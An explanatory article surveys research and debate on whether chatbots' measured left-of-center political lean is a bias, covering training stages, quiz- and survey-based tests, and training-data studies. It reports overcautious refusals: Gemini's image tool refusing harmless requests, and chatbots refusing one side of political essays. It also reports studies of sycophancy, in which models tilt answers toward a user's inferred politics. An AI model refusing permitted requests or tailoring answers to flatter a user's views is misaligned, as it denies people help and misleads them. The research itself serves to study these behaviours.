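# Is the left-of-center lean measured in language models a bias, or does it follow expert consensus?

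## The dispute and what each side means by bias

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns to produce text from large amounts of existing text. LLMs power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Since early 2023 researchers have put political questions to these chatbots, and most of their tests place the answers left of center, at least by American standards. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a test the Washington Post ran in June 2026. OpenAI's model answered 80 percent of the questions with only left-leaning arguments. Even Grok, which Musk promotes as "anti-woke", gave left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones.

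Many conservatives call the left-of-center lean measured in language models a bias, and some think the companies intended it. Others reply that the chatbots are repeating what the evidence shows, or what educated people write. A third group doubts that the tests measure a stable position at all. A model's lean is the political direction of its answers, which researchers can try to measure without deciding whether anything is wrong. Calling the lean a bias means calling it a fault, and whether it is one depends on what the answers should have been.

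### Three meanings of bias

One standard for bias is public opinion. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023) presented a tool that compares models' answers with the public's views, and a model counts as biased when its answers are far from those views. Some chatbots clearly fail this standard on the death penalty. In the Post's test, the models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek both argued against it, while Schaul noted that most Americans have supported it for decades, according to Gallup's polling.

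Whether an answer counts as left-wing also depends on which public it is compared with, and one that sounds left-wing in the United States can be centrist in Sweden. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), researchers had six models write about 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues, then compared the texts with the positions that parties took in that autumn's election. Most of the models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok was the exception, with large deviations on migration, crime and gender. The writing tasks differed from those in the American tests, so the country may not explain the whole difference in results.

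Under another standard, a model is biased when its answers depart from what the evidence supports. The usual proxy for the evidence is expert consensus, meaning a position on a question of fact that a large majority of researchers in the relevant field hold.

The remaining standard is equal treatment, under which matching requests from opposite political sides should get equally good and equally willing answers. OpenAI measures something close to this. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative watchdog, reproduced the company's list of five signs of bias: dismissing a user's viewpoint, amplifying a user's tone, presenting opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing political questions without cause. The watchdog was unimpressed and pointed to an American Enterprise Institute finding that ChatGPT rates left-leaning think tanks above right-leaning ones. Whether those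 ratings are unfair depends on how good the think tanks' work is, which none of the five signs covers.

Two questions show how the standards differ: whether humans cause climate change, and whether abortion should be legal. Suppose a chatbot answers both with a plain yes.

On climate, a yes answer meets the evidence standard because it matches an overwhelming scientific consensus. It fits public opinion less closely wherever part of the public rejects that consensus, since a model that mirrored the public would sound less certain than the scientists. Whether the chatbot meets the equal-treatment standard depends on how it handles other requests. The Washington Times (2023) reported that conservatives were posting examples of chatbots that refused to give one side of disputes over climate change and gender identity. A chatbot that writes a persuasive essay for one user but refuses to write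 the opposing essay for another treats them unequally, even if every fact it states is correct.

The evidence standard gives little help on abortion. Evidence bears on parts of the question, such as what a ban does to women's health, but it cannot settle how to weigh a woman's freedom against the moral status of a fetus. Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher who studies how Americans perceive slant in chatbots, told Schaul that people answer most political questions by taking the facts and then adding their values. Chatbots have nonetheless answered such questions as if the facts were enough. In April 2023, Brookings' *The politics of AI* tested ChatGPT by telling it to consider "facts only" and to reply "Support" or "Not support". It replied "Support" to the statement that access to abortion should be a woman's right. The instruction forced a choice, so the reply is poor evidence of what ordinary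 users saw, but no set of facts could have justified either option. Measured against public opinion, a yes on abortion may be close to the majority view in one country and far from it in another. A bare yes also fails the equal treatment standard, because it gives no space to the other side's arguments.

Someone who defends the lean with climate examples and someone who attacks it with abortion examples can therefore both be right. Equal treatment is also difficult because somebody has to decide what counts as a side. Gemini gave arguments both ways even when the Post asked whether the United States should conquer new territory for resources. No other model in that test gave arguments for conquest.

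### How a chatbot is made

Companies build a chatbot in stages, and a political lean could enter at any of them.

In pretraining, the longest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a very large collection. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation more likely. The American Mind (2023), a conservative magazine, gave the example that a model that has processed enough prayers will complete "Our Father Who art in" with "heaven". The model learns political arguments the same way, including how often and how confidently people write them, so the choice of text matters. For GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, OpenAI gave material crawled from the internet 60 percent of the weight in the training mix, curated web content 22 percent, books 16 percent and Wikipedia 3 percent, according to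 figures cited by Brookings.

The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably converse. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common online. It can also continue a union leaflet in one style and a Republican stump speech in another, so it is hard to say what its politics are.

Fine-tuning turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train this model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically requests paired with good answers. From these, it learns a tone, a format and habits such as declining certain requests.

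Many companies then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid raters compare answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which scores new answers by how much people would probably like them. The chatbot then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more common. Raters never see most of these answers, but their preferences still affect topics they did not rate, through whatever patterns the reward model found in their choices. If raters happened to favor answers that were both polite and left of center, the reward model might not separate the two qualities.

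OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that Brookings quoted, "The bias I'm most nervous about is the bias of the human feedback raters." Asked whether a company's own employees could also affect the system's bias, he answered, "One hundred percent."

Finally, companies write system instructions, which the chatbot receives before a user's first message. These change the chatbot's answers without changing the model, so a company can revise the instructions quickly.

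How much we can infer about intent from a lean depends on the stage that produced it. Someone would have to decide to put political instructions in the system prompt. A lean from pretraining could appear even if the model's developers never wanted it, and one from RLHF could come from raters who thought they were only rewarding politeness.

### The charge that companies train models to be "woke"

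In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, tweeted, "The danger of training AI to be woke—in other words, lie—is deadly." TIME's *Elon Musk Is Bringing the Culture Wars to AI* objected that this conflated two separate things, the models' tendency to state falsehoods and the companies' efforts to make them less racist and sexist. The objection is fair in some cases, since a chatbot that declines to write a slur has not said anything false. Musk's charge is stronger when a chatbot avoids or softens a true statement because it might offend.

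The following April, Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that ChatGPT "is being trained to be politically correct". Associated Press' *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023) reported that Musk promised an alternative, a "maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe." Musk also accused OpenAI's programmers of "training the AI to lie". Two months earlier, OpenAI had written that it wanted ChatGPT to avoid favoring any political group.

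Grok, which reached paying subscribers in December 2023, became an awkward test of the charge. The Press Herald reported that within two weeks right-wing users were complaining about it. Grok answered yes when a user asked whether trans women are real women, and it told an anti-vaccine influencer that vaccines do not cause autism. The psychologist Jordan Peterson called it "near as woke" as ChatGPT, and the researcher David Rozado found that the two scored similarly on political tests. Musk now blamed the training text, writing that the internet is "overrun with woke nonsense".

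That accusation differs from the one Musk made to Carlson. In a discussion of *Grok Grok*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter guessed that Musk had assumed rival companies made their models "woke" through deliberate fine-tuning, and had expected a company that skipped this step to get a neutral model. Whatever Musk assumed, Grok's early answers are good evidence that a lean can appear when a company's owner wants the opposite, though they don't establish which stage of training produced it.

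The wider conservative complaint has often been about unequal treatment. In one widely shared example, which Brookings confirmed in mid-April 2023, ChatGPT would write a poem about President Biden but not about Donald Trump. By early May it would write both. Politicians have made broader claims. Granger, a columnist for The Hill, quoted Trump's remark, made alongside an executive order on the subject, that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. *How to prevent woke AI*, a Substack essay, uses a narrower definition, under which an AI system is woke only if someone has deliberately manipulated it to favor or exclude a viewpoint. This definition is clear but hard to meet, because a score on a political test, however far left, cannot establish what anyone intended.

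### "Reality has a liberal bias"

The best-known reply began as a joke by the comedian Stephen Colbert. On April 29, 2006, he spoke at the White House Correspondents' Association dinner in the character of a conservative pundit, with President George W. Bush in attendance. He urged the audience to ignore polls that put Bush's approval at 32 percent, because polls only reflect what people think "in reality", and "reality has a well-known liberal bias". The joke was about opinion polls, but people who apply the line to chatbots usually mean one of two other things.

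Some writers attribute the lean to models following the evidence. The economist Krugman, in *The Road to MechaHitler*, asked Google whether climate change is real and whether tax cuts pay for themselves. The AI summaries answered that climate change is real and mainly human-caused, and that tax cuts rarely if ever pay for themselves in full. Krugman thinks LLMs usually summarize informed opinion well on such subjects, though he does not think they reveal reality. He argues that Republicans have taken positions contrary to that opinion, so accurate summaries look left-wing to them. The columnist Lee (2025) expressed the same view in the headline *Elon Musk's Chatbot Can Be 'Non-Woke' Or Truthful, Not Both*.

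The argument is strong for questions with factual answers, like Krugman's two examples, but it doesn't explain why a model should oppose the death penalty. Parties also change their positions. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, pointed out that most Republicans used to cite the evidence against tariffs with pride, so a model that repeats this evidence now sounds more left-wing than it once did, even though its answer hasn't changed.

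Others use "bias" to mean that models follow educated writers. In Jabberwocking's *Commercial chatbots lean to the left*, the blogger Kevin Drum suggested that the lean may arise partly because "our written culture leans a bit to the left". He thought that Silicon Valley's influence and training against racist and sexist output also played a part. Meta, which makes the Llama models, gave a similar explanation in 2025, blaming "the types of training data available on the internet", according to Gizmodo's *Meta says its latest AI model is less woke*. Musk came to agree about the cause, complaining in a post quoted by Social Media Today that "The right doesn't write very much!"

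The two versions are easy to confuse. Social Media Today answered Musk by suggesting that academic studies and journalism lean left because people who investigate a subject tend to find the left's case sounder. That may be true of vaccines, but professors and journalists also write about abortion and the death penalty, where the evidence supports their views no better than anyone else's. Pushing models to the right will make them less accurate if they follow the evidence. But if they follow the people who write the most, their lean on questions of value is the outlook of one social group, and conservatives have reason to object even though nobody planned it.

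*Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes the philosopher Dan Williams, who called LLMs "a technocratising force" that shifts influence back towards expert opinion. His description does not settle which side is right. It will reassure readers who trust experts, but not those who think experts pass off their politics as expertise.

### Doubts about the tests

A different response is that the tests are unsound. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in 2023 against a widely reported paper on ChatGPT's politics. According to Willison's summary in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, the researchers had tested an older model rather than ChatGPT and had made it choose between four degrees of agreement, whereas open-ended questions were far more likely to get balanced answers. Rozado, whose results conservatives often cite, concedes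 in his Manhattan Institute report, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, that political orientation tests (questionnaires that turn answers into a position on a political scale) have calibration biases and that forced choices are unlike normal use.

Some answers are too inconsistent to show a position. In the trial by Brookings, ChatGPT replied "Not support" both to the statement that a universal basic income would be good policy and to the statement that it would be bad policy. A user who tried only one of the two would have got a false impression of its view. ChatGPT answered other pairs of statements consistently, and those answers often leaned left. The LessWrong essay on ChatGPT's bias reran the Post's test under more realistic conditions and found that much of the one-sidedness disappeared, but a modest leftward tendency remained.

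### The Gemini images

No single episode did more to strengthen the charge of deliberate bias than the one over Gemini's image generator, which Google released in early February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, along with apparent refusals to show white people (Gizmodo, *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery*, 2024). Critics including Musk called Google "woke", and the company suspended the feature (Morris, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, 2024). Musk accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming" (IANS, 2024).

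In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) blamed two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since users around the world who ask for football players or someone walking a dog may not want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range is obviously wrong, such as those about particular historical settings. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and it refused harmless requests as if they were sensitive. Google switched off images of people until it could improve the feature and test it extensively. Raghavan did not promise that Gemini would produce no more embarrassing results.

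This is weak evidence about the politics of text answers. The pictures came from a separate model, Imagen 2, and the tuning Raghavan described concerned who appears in a picture. Nothing he described would push an answer about taxes or abortion left or right. A fault specific to Google also can't explain why other companies' chatbots, including Grok, lean left.

Critics had an understandable reason to see intent. Google denied that it wanted inaccurate pictures or refusals to depict any group, but it said it had deliberately adjusted the product to show more varied people. Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reported that some critics blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw a good-faith attempt that went wrong. The same culture could in principle have shaped Gemini's text, and when Rozado's tests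 that year placed Gemini furthest left among the major chatbots, Drum called the result "no surprise". By June 2026 the pattern had reversed. Gemini gave both sides in more than 90 percent of its answers in the Post's test, and Schaul singled it out as the exception among one-sided rivals.

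## How the lean is measured and how far the measurements hold

Google may have changed Gemini between 2024 and 2026, but Rozado and the Post also measured different things. A score depends heavily on how researchers turn a chatbot's text into a political position.

The oldest method is to give a chatbot a quiz written for people. The most widely used quiz, the Political Compass Test, has 62 propositions and allows four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The answers produce two scores, one from left to right on economics and the other from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions. In January 2023 Jochen Hartmann and two colleagues in Germany concluded from this quiz and from European voting guides that ChatGPT had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation", as Brookings reported. Later that year Fabio Motoki and colleagues in Britain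 and Brazil found that ChatGPT's answers favored the Democrats in the United States and Labour in Britain, according to Communications of the ACM.

### Comparing models with survey respondents

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used polls to examine whose opinions the models' answers resemble, which a quiz score doesn't show. They built a dataset, OpinionQA, from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 Pew Research Center surveys and the answers of thousands of Americans. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs.

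The researchers recorded the probability a model gave to each answer, not just the answer it chose. An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so they could take its probabilities for "A", "B", "C" and "D" and rescale them to add up to one. They then compared this spread of answers with the spread among all Americans, or among any of 60 groups such as Democrats or people over 65.

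They measure the gap between two spreads with the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of shifting that turns one spread into the other. Neighboring options are one step apart, so moving a person from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" counts as a smaller shift than moving them to "not at all". They divide the average number of steps by the largest possible number, which is one less than the number of options, to get a normalized distance between 0 and 1.

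Take an invented question with four options. The model always picks option 1. Democrats split 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent across the options, and Republicans split 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. The distances are then:

- Democrats: (0.50 × 0) + (0.30 × 1) + (0.15 × 2) + (0.05 × 3) = 0.75 steps, and 0.75 ÷ 3 = 0.25
- Republicans: (0.10 × 0) + (0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.40 × 3) = 2.00 steps, and 2.00 ÷ 3 = 0.67

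The model is much closer to the Democrats. Some distance remains even though it picked their most common answer, because half of them chose something else. So a model scores worse for being too uniform as well as for leaning one way.

Both effects appeared in the results. Santurkar and colleagues calculated similarity as one minus the distance, averaged over all the questions. OpenAI's base model davinci was about equally similar to liberals (0.774) and conservatives (0.773). For text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had fine-tuned with human feedback, the figures were 0.721 and 0.683. The fine-tuned model was therefore closer to liberals than to conservatives, but it resembled both groups less than the base model did. It typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option, and its approval of Joe Biden was above 99 percent, which exaggerates liberal opinion more than it reflects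 the range of views among liberals.

OpenAI's fine-tuned models generally came closest to liberal, well-educated and high-income Americans, while the base models came closest to moderates and people on lower incomes. But AI21's fine-tuned model behaved much like a base model, and on religion even text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives.

### Rozado's eleven tests

The broadest study using political quizzes is Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), which gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each chatbot took each test ten times, for a total of 2,640 sittings. Rozado asked every question in a fresh conversation, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and added randomly chosen neutral wording that pushed the chatbot to pick an option. A separate OpenAI model matched each reply to one of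 the permitted answers. Rozado checked a sample by hand and agreed with its matches 93 percent of the time.

On the Political Compass Test, where each scale runs from −10 to 10, the chatbots averaged −3.69 on economics and −4.19 on social questions, which is clearly left of center and libertarian but far from the ends of the scales. Most of the other tests showed a lean in the same direction. In the American edition of a quiz that matches people with parties, the chatbots' answers agreed more with the Democrats and Greens than with the Republicans and Libertarians.

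The Nolan Test, however, classified most of the same chatbots as centrists. Rozado had no explanation and called for more work on whether such tests are valid. Each test has its own questions and its own definition of the center, so a chatbot can score as left-wing on one and moderate on another even if it expresses the same views on both. The agreement among the other tests is good evidence that the chatbots lean left, but much weaker evidence of how far.

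Rozado also tested five base models, which scored near the center, about where random answers would. He treated this result as inconclusive because the models were often incoherent. About 42 percent of their replies matched no permitted answer, and on a sample of their replies Rozado agreed with the scoring program only 56 percent of the time. Moderate answers can produce a score near zero, but so can contradictory answers that cancel out, which Rozado thought explained the base models' scores.

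In a last experiment, Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, in different political directions. He trained one version on text from left-leaning publications such as The Atlantic and The New Yorker, and another on National Review, The American Conservative and writers such as Thomas Sowell. He also trained both on AI-written answers with the matching slant. About 7 million tokens (words or parts of words) were enough to move each version the intended way, a tiny fraction of what pretraining uses. A developer could therefore make a partisan chatbot cheaply. Rozado says explicitly that his results are not evidence that any company had done so on purpose.

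### The "spinning arrow"

Most of this research forces models to choose an answer. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 studies that used the Political Compass Test on LLMs, 10 of which pressed the model to pick one of the four answers. When the team ran the test on ten models without that pressure, three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and the fourth did so once. Even the model that chose most often failed to choose about a quarter of the time. In a sample of these non-answers, 63 percent gave arguments for both sides.

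The researchers also tried stronger pressure, such as adding that the user would otherwise lose their job. This worked on GPT-3.5 but hardly at all on GPT-4. They argued that if a model takes a side only under pressure, that side is weak evidence of how it usually behaves.

Small changes in wording also changed the scores. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on economics and −1.9 on social questions when the team asked how it "perceives" each proposition, and −3.2 and −4.4 when they told it to "state" its opinion. That difference is larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart for 2020. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions.

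When the researchers asked for a blog post or an opinion piece instead, the two models they tested reversed their usual answer on roughly a third of the propositions. On economics, about two thirds of GPT-3.5's reversals were from left to right. But every reversal by either model went from agreeing to disagreeing. A left-leaning model that disagrees more often will reject some left-wing propositions it used to accept, so part of the rightward movement may have little to do with politics.

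Rozado replied that the lean was in the same direction for most chatbots and on most tests. Scores typically varied by only about 8 percent between repeats of a test, even though the wording changed. He accepted the objection to forced-choice questions.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Röttger and colleagues kept one wording for a whole test, so its effect built up over 62 questions. Rozado drew a new wording for each question, which would tend to average such effects out. In the "spinning arrow" experiments, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings, so "spinning" is too strong a word. But the critique does show that a single score shouldn't be treated as precise, and that one answer shouldn't be quoted as a model's opinion.

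Rozado's 2025 report for the Manhattan Institute went some way toward meeting the objection he had accepted. Three of its four methods used free text from 20 chatbots:

- He counted phrases that one party uses far more than the other in Congress, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "balanced budget" for Republicans. All the chatbots wrote more like Democrats.
- He had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, label policy recommendations on 27 topics as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Most were left-leaning.
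- He had the same model rate how positively the chatbots wrote about 290 public figures. They were generally kinder to those on the left.

Each method has a weakness. Rozado conceded that the Democrats' phrases may be more common in everyday English, text about politicians can be negative because of what they did, and GPT-4o mini may have a lean of its own. These weaknesses are different enough that they probably don't explain why all three methods, and the quizzes that made up the fourth, showed a left lean. The free text also showed a mild left lean in base models that did not appear in the quizzes. Google made both the least left-leaning chatbot in the combined ranking, a small model called Gemma, and the most left-leaning, Gemini 1.5 Flash.

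### When the user's politics change

The questioner is anonymous in all these tests, which matters if models are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to give the answer a user seems to want. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) kept the questions the same and changed only what the questioner said about themselves. They collected 30,990 responses from six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1.

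With no introduction, all six models leaned left on the Political Compass Test, on a Pew quiz and on Pew's survey questions. Törnberg and Schimmel scored the survey questions with OpinionQA's distance measure. Depending on the model, 70 to 77 percent of answers to the 500 questions that most divide the parties were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'.

The researchers then put one sentence in front of each question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share closer to Democrats fell to between 14 and 43 percent. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six models crossed to the right of center. The matching sentence from a progressive Democrat raised the share only to between 85 and 93 percent. The average shift to the right was eight times the shift to the left, measured in Wasserstein distance. Some of that imbalance arises because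 the models started on the left and had less room to move further left.

Törnberg and Schimmel think part of the measured lean comes from models adapting their answers to an imagined academic when the questioner is anonymous. When asked to describe the anonymous questioner, the models nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer that person wanted, they picked the Democratic one 75 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for a declared progressive.

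That part of the argument is less secure than the shift itself. A model's stated reasons may not match how it produced the answer. And when the questioner was a retiree or an "ordinary American" filling in a survey, the answers moved only slightly to the right, less than a tenth as far as they did for the conservative Republican. If deference to academics explained most of the lean, the answers to a retiree should have moved further. Some models may also have taken the Republican's sentence as an instruction to answer like a Republican, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this is almost certainly part of the effect. They say the default lean is real, but they reject reading it as a fixed position that every user will encounter.

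Longer answers shift as well. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had 13 models comment on short news items after receiving a profile of the user, such as a religious conservative or a progressive. Three LLMs, two of which were among the 13, scored the comments from −10 (left) to 10 (right). All 13 models moved toward the politics they associated with the profile, even though the user had expressed no opinion. Mistral Small's full range was 4 points, while some models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, shifted by up to 9 points to the right and 7 to the left. Those leftward shifts were nearly as large as the rightward ones, so the eightfold imbalance may not carry over from survey questions to ordinary writing.

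A chatbot that remembers its users could therefore give a known conservative quite different answers from the ones an anonymous tester gets.

### Open answers, judged by people and by the Post

Researchers can also measure the lean without quizzes by asking people to rate models' answers. In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, working with Stanford and its Hoover Institution, had 10,007 Americans rate answers from 24 models. Readers saw nearly all the leading models as left-leaning. Democrats saw the lean too, so it is hard to attribute the result to conservative suspicion. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, people found the answers less biased and better, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. One neutral answer on the death penalty included strong arguments from both sides and the fact that the states remain divided.

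Hall acknowledged that perceptions are an imperfect measure of slant. A true statement can sound partisan to a reader who rejects it, so these ratings can't distinguish a slanted answer from an accurate but unwelcome one. They do show that readers can notice the lean in ordinary prose, even if they don't know the Political Compass test.

The Post's June 2026 test also used written answers, and counted how often a model gave arguments from one side only. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* listed the results for all six models:

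| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its model Arya on "Christian values and conservative principles", but Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, and its position on trans rights was exclusively right-leaning, which matches Elon Musk's. GPT-5.5 gave a purely right-leaning answer only once.

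A high figure in this table means the answers were one-sided, which is a fault if models should treat both sides equally but not always if they should follow the evidence. The Decoder objected that the right-leaning position on some of the topics conflicts with the scientific consensus, and on those topics a one-sided answer may be correct. The figures also depend on how the Post asked its questions, as the LessWrong rerun showed.

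### Other countries and later models

European tests compare models with European parties, and the lean usually looks smaller on them. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen (2026) gave chatbots a quiz that a Danish news outlet had made for the 2022 election, and all of them scored at the center or to the left of it. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote on more than 15,000 motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, then compared the votes with those of the parties. The models' votes were closest to those of left-wing and centrist parties and far from those of the conservative right. In the Netherlands, their economic positions fell between about 4 and 6 on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), which is barely left-wing. Most of the models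 were small and old by 2026 standards, so current chatbots may vote differently.

There is less evidence about change over time. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* described quizzes given to seven chatbots after the shift of power in Washington and found that only Grok had changed much.

Gemini's apparent move to the center is hard to interpret. In April 2026, two months before the Post's test, Törnberg and Schimmel found Gemini 2.5 Flash tied with DeepSeek-R1 as the furthest left of their six models on the Political Compass Test. The Post used a newer Gemini and let it answer at length. Google may have shifted the model toward the center, or Gemini may lean left mainly when it has to choose an option and can't present both sides. Distinguishing between these explanations would require giving both versions the same test.

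Törnberg and Schimmel came close to that comparison for ChatGPT by testing two generations of OpenAI's models side by side. GPT-4o, from 2024, and GPT-5, from 2025, had almost the same default score on the Political Compass Test, about −1.1 on a scale from −2 to 2. In response to the conservative Republican, GPT-4o moved only to −0.50, still on the left, while GPT-5 moved to 0.47, on the right.

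## Where the lean comes from and whether it follows the evidence

How far left a chatbot scores depends on the test and on who seems to be asking. But chatbots nearly always lean left by default, even Grok, whose owner wanted the opposite. That suggests a shared cause, and there are at least two candidates: the companies pretrain on similar text and fine-tune for similar goals.

### What the training text contains

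In an early experiment in 2023, Shangbin Feng and colleagues pretrained models on politically slanted text and found that this shifted the models' output, according to a summary in *MillStone* (2025). Slanted text can therefore produce a lean, but the experiment doesn't show how slanted ordinary training text is.

For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled documents from the pretraining data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used two LLMs to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 95 percent were neutral, mostly because they had nothing to do with politics. Among the rest, there were between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Any lean in the classifying models could skew these ratios. In checks against human labels, they missed left-leaning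 documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true ratio may be higher.

The researchers also compared the text with the models' answers on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. The models generally took the positions that were more common in the text, and took them most firmly where the text was most one-sided (average correlation 0.88). Base models mostly leaned the same way as finished models, but more weakly.

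Eight issues is a small sample, and Ceron and colleagues say that a correlation does not prove a cause. The pretraining collections were also so similar that a model would probably match a collection it never trained on about as well as its own.

### What fine-tuning adds

Santurkar and colleagues had found base models further to the right than fine-tuned ones, and Rozado had found them near the center in his quizzes, which suggested that fine-tuning caused the lean. Those results are compatible with Ceron and colleagues' if base models lean slightly left, their erratic answers hide the lean, and fine-tuning strengthens it. OLMo 3, the only one of the three models with public data for each stage, fits that explanation. Its first set of fine-tuning examples contained less politics than the pretraining text, but had 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. On five of the eight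 issues, the examples took a significantly stronger position than the pretraining text did.

Human preferences may add to the lean. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had each of three publicly available reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

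Work on other political preferences also points to the later stages of training. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared base and finished models from seven developers on geopolitical questions. The base models were often much more neutral, and for six of the seven developers, later training moved the answers toward the developer's own country or region. This shows that a company's training can give a model a political direction that its pretraining text did not, though the study didn't measure left-right lean.

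### Is the lean inevitable?

The philosopher Thilo Hagendorff argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) that a well-trained model will almost inevitably lean left. Fine-tuning usually aims to make a model helpful, harmless and honest. In his account, harmlessness in practice means avoiding hate speech, exclusion and unfair treatment, which are central concerns of the left. Honesty means following the evidence and expert consensus, which people on the far right reject more often on climate change and vaccines. He concludes that a harmless and honest model must lean left, and that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against safe models.

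The step about honesty can only explain a lean on questions that have factual answers. Harmlessness has to explain the rest, and it is a weaker premise than it looks, because a rule against harm favors one side only after somebody has decided which harms count. For example, opponents of abortion think it gravely harms a fetus, and supporters of long prison sentences want to prevent harm to future victims.

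Hagendorff nearly concedes this. He notes that conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, and that AI companies' guidelines leave these out. But a company could choose to include them. He also cites studies that associate left-led governments with lower inequality and better health. These findings are correlations, and they favor the left only for someone who already puts equality and harm avoidance ahead of other aims.

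Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, asked seven chatbots to rank five moral principles. All seven put care first and fairness second, ahead of loyalty, authority and purity, as Hagendorff would expect. But their results on a dozen political scales ranged from clearly liberal (GPT-4o and Perplexity) to no measurable lean (Gemini 2.5 Flash). Törnberg and Schimmel found the same Gemini model tied for furthest left on the Political Compass Test, so it is not a clear counterexample to Hagendorff. At most, the Gemini result suggests that ranking care and fairness first doesn't determine how a model answers political questions.

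### Training on facts alone

To study honesty in isolation, Fulay and colleagues trained their own reward models to score true statements above false ones, without using anyone's preferences. They used four datasets: tricky general questions, facts from Wikipedia, school-type science, and everyday facts and falsehoods written by LLMs. They trained base models of three sizes on each dataset, then had the 12 resulting models score the same political pairs as before. Left-leaning statements got the higher average score from 11 of the 12.

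The lean might have come from political content in the factual datasets. The researchers found such content in about 2 percent of one dataset and under 1 percent of the others, and removed it before training. Style could also explain the lean. For example, if false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, a reward model could learn to give lower scores to statements containing that word. To test this, the researchers trained a simple program that uses only runs of up to three words. It had the same lean with the LLM-written facts, so style may explain that result, but it showed no consistent pattern with the other three datasets.

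Hagendorff suggests that training models to be truthful pushes them left because it teaches them to accept the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate. Fulay and colleagues' results by topic don't fit this explanation well. Their truth-trained models preferred left-leaning statements most strongly on labor unions, where no comparable consensus exists, while the preference on climate change was close to the study's baseline. On taxes and the death penalty, right-leaning statements scored higher. Science questions don't imply a view on unions or the death penalty, so the training may instead have brought out associations the models had already picked up in pretraining, though Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open.

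The experiment has other limits. The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small for a language model. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and it may have made the left-leaning ones sound more reasonable. A reward model's scores are also only one influence on what a chatbot writes.

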